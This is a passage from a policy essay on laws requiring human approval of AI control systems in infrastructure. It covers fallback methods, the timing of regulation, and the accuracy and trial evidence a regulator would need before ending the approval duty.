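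The claim that no less burdensome rule works as well as mandatory human approval is therefore false for most automatic equipment and doubtful for frequent decisions with measurable results. It is much more plausible for a large dam release or an evacuation, where local facts change quickly and there is time to check them. Requiring approval only for such decisions would avoid most of the objections that the rule is too broad or causes delay. A council would also have to approve a sea wall, but its vote would be worth little without public reasons and institutional oversight of the tool.

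### Acting before AI is hard to remove

In a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky propose a "resilience agenda" of measures to help infrastructure withstand AI failures and recover from them. They draw these measures from good practice in adopting earlier technologies, and address them to federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies. They want action now because they expect problems to become much harder and more expensive to fix once AI is part of how infrastructure works.

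Supporters of a legal requirement compare AI with the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. A utility that wants a manual fallback can require one in the contract when it buys an AI controller. If it waits ten years, it might have to replace the controller, reinstall local switches and train staff who have never operated the pumps themselves.

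Pendleton and colleagues also point out that infrastructure and AI depend on each other, since data centres need power, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator needs a cloud-based AI system to restore power, and the data centre running it has lost power, the operator may be unable to use the system. Requiring a person to approve the system's recommendations would not help, because there would be none to approve. A law on resilience would therefore have to require operators to keep a fallback method that works without the AI and to practise it regularly.

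Early rules can also lock in mistakes. A law passed in 2026 that required a person to approve every automatic action might stop utilities from buying better controls in 2030. Rules about fallback and records carry less risk than rules about how people and software should divide the work, because almost any good system will need fallback and records. The Carnegie paper's argument about timing therefore supports early laws on fallback more strongly than it supports requiring human approval of each decision.

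### When the duty could end

Human review can do more harm than good once a system is accurate enough, so a permanent duty to obtain human approval could eventually make people less safe. Lawmakers could require a regulator to reconsider the duty every few years, but they would need to decide what evidence would justify ending it.

A regulator can start with a system's record of accuracy. If the system makes no serious errors in 3,000 independent decisions, the regulator can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 decisions without a serious error. A leak detector might produce that record in a year, but a tool for choosing sea walls will never make enough decisions to do so.

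The record also has to cover extreme weather, because thirty thousand correct decisions in ordinary weather are little evidence of how the system would handle a storm stronger than any in its training data. A utility could test the system on simulated storms and on past disasters kept out of the training data. If the system did badly, the law could still require human approval in extreme weather after dropping the requirement for ordinary days.

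Even a very accurate system might do better with a human reviewer, so the regulator would need to compare the software with and without one. It could randomly assign some decisions to each group if errors during the trial would not do grave harm. If serious errors occur in 1% of decisions without review and 0.6% with it, the trial would need nearly 8,000 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of dam releases would be both dangerous and too small, so the regulator would have to rely on simulations and should demand stronger evidence before it ended the duty to obtain human approval.

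Someone other than the operator should decide whether the evidence is sufficient to end human approval. SB 833's exception would have let agencies' own staff decide. The decision should also apply only to a specific version of the system and a specific use. If the vendor retrains the model or the utility moves it to another river, human approval should resume until new tests justify ending it again. Approval can resume only if someone still knows how to do the job, so a utility might have to keep a few trained engineers who run regular exercises without the software.

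Even a system that predicted floods perfectly would need a rule for deciding whether to flood farmland or a bridge. If elected officials have set that rule and review it regularly, an engineer may no longer need to approve each release of water. If nobody has set it, the law should still require that approval, however accurate the forecasts become.
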